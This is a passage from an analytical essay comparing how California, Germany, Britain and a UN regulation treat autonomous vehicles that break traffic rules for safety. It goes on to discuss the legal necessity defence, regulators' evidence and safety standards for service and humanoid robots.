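A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run a commercial driverless service in the state. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to certify that it has designed the car to obey the state's Vehicle Code and local traffic ordinances, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of its occupants or other road users. The DMV adopted a long revision of its rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). It kept this exception and changed only some of the terms around it.

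"Necessary" suggests that the exception applies only when the car has no lawful way to achieve the same safety, but "enhance" sets no minimum gain. The exception also doesn't require any comparison of risks. If a car sped to get a sick passenger to hospital, as in Mirsky's example, the company could argue that speeding made an occupant safer, even though it put pedestrians in more danger. A court might decide that the gain has to outweigh the danger, but it would have to read that condition into the exception.

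The exception is part of a promise about the car's design, so it doesn't automatically excuse an individual violation. Police in California can now cite driverless cars (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026). An officer who sees one cross a solid line can't tell whether it did so for safety, to save time or by mistake.

California is stricter with heavy driverless trucks, which the new rules allow on its roads for the first time. They may run only on specified routes. A truck may take an alternate route only if it has to keep moving for safety, and "not for the purpose of continuing the movement for a commercial reason". If a truck would exceed a height, length or weight limit on an official detour, the company must make sure that the truck can park legally while somebody checks whether it can take the detour lawfully and safely. The exception for cars does not explicitly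 ban commercial reasons, but crossing a line only to save time would be unlikely to enhance safety.

After growing complaints from emergency crews about stationary robotaxis, further rules took effect in July 2026. Companies must now answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override, according to the trucking news site CDLLife. Local emergency officials can also declare temporary exclusion zones and notify companies electronically.

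A company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid such a zone for as long as the officials specify. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department narrowed its draft definition to this duty after commenters objected that the draft went further than the statute. Sending the instruction doesn't guarantee that every car can get out. If the only exit from a zone crosses a solid line, the car has to violate either the instruction or the traffic code. The safety exception would probably favour leaving if the car was blocking a fire crew.

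*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports a further rule in October that penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. That is a long time at a fire, so the fine applies only to the worst obstructions. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, area or speed. Given these powers, a company can't assume that stopping a car carries no legal risk.

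### Germany: stop and ask

Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in July 2021, requires an autonomous car to follow the traffic rules by itself. If the car could continue only by breaking road traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition, stopping in as safe a place as possible.

The car then proposes one or more manoeuvres to a "technical supervisor", who can work remotely, and sends data about the situation. The supervisor decides whether to approve a manoeuvre. If a broken-down truck blocked the lane, for example, the car would stop behind it and suggest crossing the line, and the supervisor would check the pictures before letting it proceed.

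The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor gives it. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the car must refuse it and enter a minimal risk condition. German law therefore requires a form of intelligent disobedience, although the car still needs the supervisor's approval to break a traffic rule.

This arrangement makes the car's behaviour easier to predict and ensures that a person has considered each rule-breaking manoeuvre. However, requests for help can arrive faster than staff can answer them, as happened to Waymo during the San Francisco power cut. The supervisor's approval also adds little safety if the car's cameras can't see past the truck, because the supervisor has the same blocked view and can't tell any better than the car whether a motorcycle is coming.

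The stop-and-ask procedure is for continuing a journey, so a car can't use it when a child runs into the road. For emergencies, section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and it may not weigh one life against another by personal characteristics such as age. The section doesn't expressly settle whether the system may cross a solid line to avoid hitting the child. Requiring an accident-avoidance system and then forbidding that swerve would make little sense, but a manufacturer has to rely on that interpretation, whereas in California it could point to an explicit exception.

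### Britain: ten principles without a ranking

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel "safely and legally". It defines travelling legally as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act therefore doesn't require perfect compliance with traffic law, but it has no general exception for breaking that law for safety reasons.

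The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had considered this standard alongside two others: a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver.

In June 2026, the Department for Transport published ten draft principles. Three of them bear directly on breaking rules:

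- Principle 1: vehicles should use the road "in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code".
- Principle 3: they should take "contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm".
- Principle 5: they should "behave in a predictable manner", which includes behaving in a way that other road users understand and signalling clearly.

Principle 1 has no exception for safety, and the draft doesn't rank the ten principles. The minister must have "particular regard" to all of them when deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough to authorise. A manufacturer could therefore rank principle 3 above principle 1 for a swerve, and the minister could agree or disagree after seeing how the car behaves in tests.

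British traffic law avoids many conflicts through its own exceptions, such as the one for passing a stationary vehicle on a road with double white lines, but some conflicts remain. The Highway Code advises drivers making way for an ambulance not to mount the kerb, although about half of those who answered the Law Commissions' question would let an automated car mount it. Principle 8 requires cars to interact safely with emergency services, so it could conflict with another principle over whether a car blocking an ambulance on a narrow street should use the pavement.

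Under principle 10, any human driving data a company relies on should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, paying attention and following the traffic rules. A company therefore couldn't easily use the fact that most people drive slightly over the speed limit to justify a car that does the same. But local drivers may be used to this slight speeding, so principle 10 could make cars less predictable to the people around them, which principle 5 is meant to prevent.

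Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted explainability among the principles. The Department for Transport left it out because it thought other parts of the regulatory framework could deal with explainability better. The ten principles were a draft when the consultation closed on 9 September 2026, so ministers could still add an exception to principle 1 or rank the ten.

### The United Nations regulation

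In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two parallel texts, a UN regulation and a global technical regulation, to suit countries with different systems for approving vehicles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says both texts require a system to avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects, comply with traffic laws and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

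Traffic laws remain national, so what a car must do to comply with them varies by country. A car approved under the same regulation in two countries could cross the line to pass a stopped truck in Britain but have to wait in the other country if its law has no such exception. Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation* adds that the system must respond appropriately in normal driving, in critical situations and when something fails. The duty to avoid collisions gives a manufacturer an argument for swerving across a line, but not permission to break the local traffic code.

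The regulation wasn't yet in force in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, and it would take effect on the day of adoption, probably at the end of January 2027. Countries that object, or give notice that they don't intend to apply it yet, won't be bound by it on that date.

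Officials are also writing guidance on how to interpret the regulation, including when a car disrupts traffic unreasonably. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to clarify that a car may slow for traffic lights or wait at an unprotected turn, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. Waiting for hours behind a broken-down truck would be harder to justify. The regulation may therefore discourage excessive caution, though it doesn't specify a time limit for waiting.

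Further draft guidance lists the instructions that officials may give a car, such as to pull over, move out of the way or not overtake. Officials may give these instructions through lights, sirens, recorded messages or written signs (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A car that recognised the signal not to overtake would have stayed behind the highway patrol's traffic break in San Francisco. The guidance was still being revised in 2026, with a new version due at a working group's September session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

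In 2019, guidelines from the European Commission already required automated vehicles to show "predictable and careful behaviour" and, in a separate item, to follow the traffic rules. Listing the two requirements separately doesn't help engineers decide what a vehicle should do when obeying a rule would surprise people.

### Two situations under each law

Applying each law to the same two situations shows how the laws differ. In the first, a truck blocks the car's lane, and local law forbids crossing the solid line, even to pass it. In the second, a child runs into the road, and the car can avoid hitting her only by swerving across an empty lane.

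| Law | The blocked lane | The child |
|---|---|---|
| California | May cross only if that makes someone safer, for example because waiting is dangerous | May cross |
| Germany | Must stop and propose a manoeuvre to a supervisor | Must try to avoid harm, but section 1e doesn't expressly permit the crossing |
| Britain (draft principles) | No exception, though the minister weighs all ten principles | No exception, but principle 3 favours swerving |
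| UN regulation | Depends on national traffic law | Must avoid the collision and also comply with national traffic law |

People disagree more about the blocked lane than about the child, although much less is at stake. Hardly anyone would design a car to hit a child rather than cross a lane line. Waiting behind a truck is often only inconvenient, so the law has to specify how much inconvenience or indirect danger justifies crossing the line, and whether a company or a person makes that decision.

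A manufacturer that sells the same car in several countries needs software that can apply each country's traffic laws. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system that looks up the laws for the car's location and uses a language model to interpret them. It distinguishes binding laws from advice, which would be useful in Britain because the Highway Code contains both. But a mistake in interpretation could put the wrong country's exception into every car.

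Traffic laws also change after a car leaves the factory, so the California DMV requires manufacturers to provide software updates by the date a change takes effect. If someone other than the manufacturer owns or leases the car, the manufacturer must not let it drive itself on public roads until it has received the available updates.

### Why the necessity defence transfers poorly

A human driver who breaks a rule to prevent something worse may have a defence of necessity. In *R v Willer* (1986), England's Court of Appeal quashed the reckless driving conviction of a man who had driven onto a pavement to escape a gang. English courts usually call this version of the defence duress of circumstances. It applies when someone acts reasonably and proportionately to avoid a threat of death or serious injury.

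California's standard jury instruction on necessity lists the conditions in more detail. The defendant must have acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm and had no adequate legal alternative. She must have reasonably believed that the act was necessary, and it must not have created a greater danger than the one she avoided. She also must not have contributed substantially to the emergency.

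Most of these conditions are hard to meet when a company decides in advance that its cars may break a rule. Nobody faces an emergency when an engineer writes the exception. The engineer also has legal alternatives that a driver lacks, such as making the car approach blind bends more slowly, fitting a better sensor or keeping the car off certain roads. If the car was going too fast for what its sensors could detect, its maker may have helped to create the emergency.

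The condition about belief causes a further problem. A driver who mistakes a shadow for a child and swerves may still have a defence, because the law judges her on what she reasonably believed. A company, however, can measure how often its software makes this mistake. In the earlier example of a fleet with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about eleven in every twelve departures were mistakes. Each might look excusable on its own, but the company would have known the proportion before it released the software.

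The company arguably deserves more generous judgment than a driver in one respect. It has months to consider the choice, can test it in simulation and can ask a regulator for approval, whereas a driver has about a second. This is an argument for giving companies permission beforehand, on verifiable conditions, rather than broadening an excuse that courts apply afterwards.

A state may be unable to authorise in advance an act that a court might later excuse. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people on board, but the judges said they were not deciding how criminal law would treat someone who shot one down anyway. The decision doesn't prevent legislators from allowing a machine to cross a painted line, because that is far less serious than killing passengers. It would matter for software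 that planned to sacrifice one person to save others.

Necessity is also a defence to a criminal charge, and with a driverless car there may be nobody to charge. Under the British Act, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, and the company behind the car faces regulatory penalties instead. A regulator deciding whether to suspend an authorisation has to consider how the car will behave on future trips as well as whether one manoeuvre was excusable.

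### What regulators can check

A law can settle who may decide to break a rule and who is accountable for it. People can then plan around that arrangement, even if another would prevent more injuries. California lets the company's software make a decision that Germany reserves for a supervisor, and neither law establishes which arrangement hurts fewer people.

The evidence that companies must supply doesn't settle whether an autonomous car should depart from its script. The California DMV requires most applicants to have driven at least 50,000 test miles on public roads. A company with no crashes in 50,000 miles could be 95% confident only that its true crash rate was below about 60 per million miles. Human drivers had about 4 crashes per million miles in the comparison by Teoh and colleagues. Situations where a departure would prevent harm are rarer than ordinary driving, so the cars might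 not meet one during the test.

The company must therefore also describe its safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe, and summarise the supporting evidence, which can include simulations of rare situations that do not come up in test driving. This is a sensible approach for a car that uses judgement, but the company writes the argument, and its quality depends on how critically someone else reads it. The DMV may bring in outside experts to help review it.

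California also requires each car to carry a recorder that saves at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. Such data would have been valuable to the investigators of the Tempe and San Francisco accidents. But the rule doesn't require the company to keep a record when a car crosses a solid line for no good reason and hits nothing, so a regulator couldn't calculate how often departures were right.

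The 2026 revision removed one possible source of that information. Companies used to report every time a test driver switched off the automated system. They must now report only the times a driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. The California DMV argues that the old reports included many routine and precautionary interventions and gave little insight into safety. That criticism is fair, since frequent interventions could reflect a cautious driver rather than a bad car. But software that breaks a rule at the wrong time may be working as designed, so an intervention that prevents the mistake may now go unreported.

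Britain's Department for Transport decided against a numerical safety target for self-driving cars, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It expects early British fleets to be too small for statistically reliable results, and injury figures arrive only after a minister has had to decide on authorisation. It proposes to test the cars' behaviour instead, assuming that cars that behave like careful and competent drivers will make the roads safer.

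The assumption is plausible for keeping a safe distance or slowing in fog. It is less plausible for rare departures, because examiners may prefer the manoeuvre that looks careful, just as people in Meder and colleagues' experiments preferred braking in lane even when swerving carried less risk. The Act requires an annual report on how authorised vehicles perform. If that report included the numbers of justified and unjustified departures as well as injuries, it could eventually show whether the assumption holds.

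### Service robots

Service robots have no equivalent of a traffic code, so their designers rely more on safety standards. The main one for robots used in homes and care settings is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2014. It covers robots that fetch things, support a person's movements or carry people. Manufacturers must identify the hazards of normal use and foreseeable misuse, remove those they can, add safeguards against the rest and warn users about any remaining risk.

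ISO 13482 treats a robot's wrong autonomous decisions as one of these hazards. A manufacturer can make the decisions more reliable or limit the damage from wrong ones, for instance by keeping the robot slow and its grip weak. This approach suits a robot that carries laundry, but it is less helpful for a robotic guide for blind people, whose decision to refuse an order is itself a safeguard. The guide's maker would have to show both that the robot refuses at the right moments and that a wrong decision does little damage.

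The method also assumes that the manufacturer can foresee most situations the robot will meet. Ertle and colleagues considered this nearly impossible for robots in ordinary homes. Such standards are voluntary, but in the European Union a manufacturer that follows a recognised one can usually presume that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, restricts departures more tightly. For machines that learn or act with some autonomy, the control system must not cause actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". People must also be able to correct the machine at all times. Mirsky's warehouse robot, which leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire, would seem to break the rule on movement space unless its maker had included the escape route in that space. A robot that refuses to move stays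 within its space, so the regulation allows refusals more readily than interventions.

Humanoid robots challenge the more basic assumption that a robot becomes safe when it stops. A low, wheeled delivery robot usually stays upright when someone presses its emergency stop, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance and falls if the button cuts it. A child standing beside the robot would be safer if it had kept moving. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h.

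Industrial robots that must actively balance can fall when their power is cut, so ISO has been developing a separate standard for them, ISO 25785-1. One solution is for the robot to crouch or sit before the power goes off. This takes a moment and some floor space, and the robot keeps moving after someone presses the stop button. Designers can specify this delay in advance, as SAE International does for a car that keeps control of the steering through a tight curve. The delay will protect bystanders only if they know which way the robot will go down.
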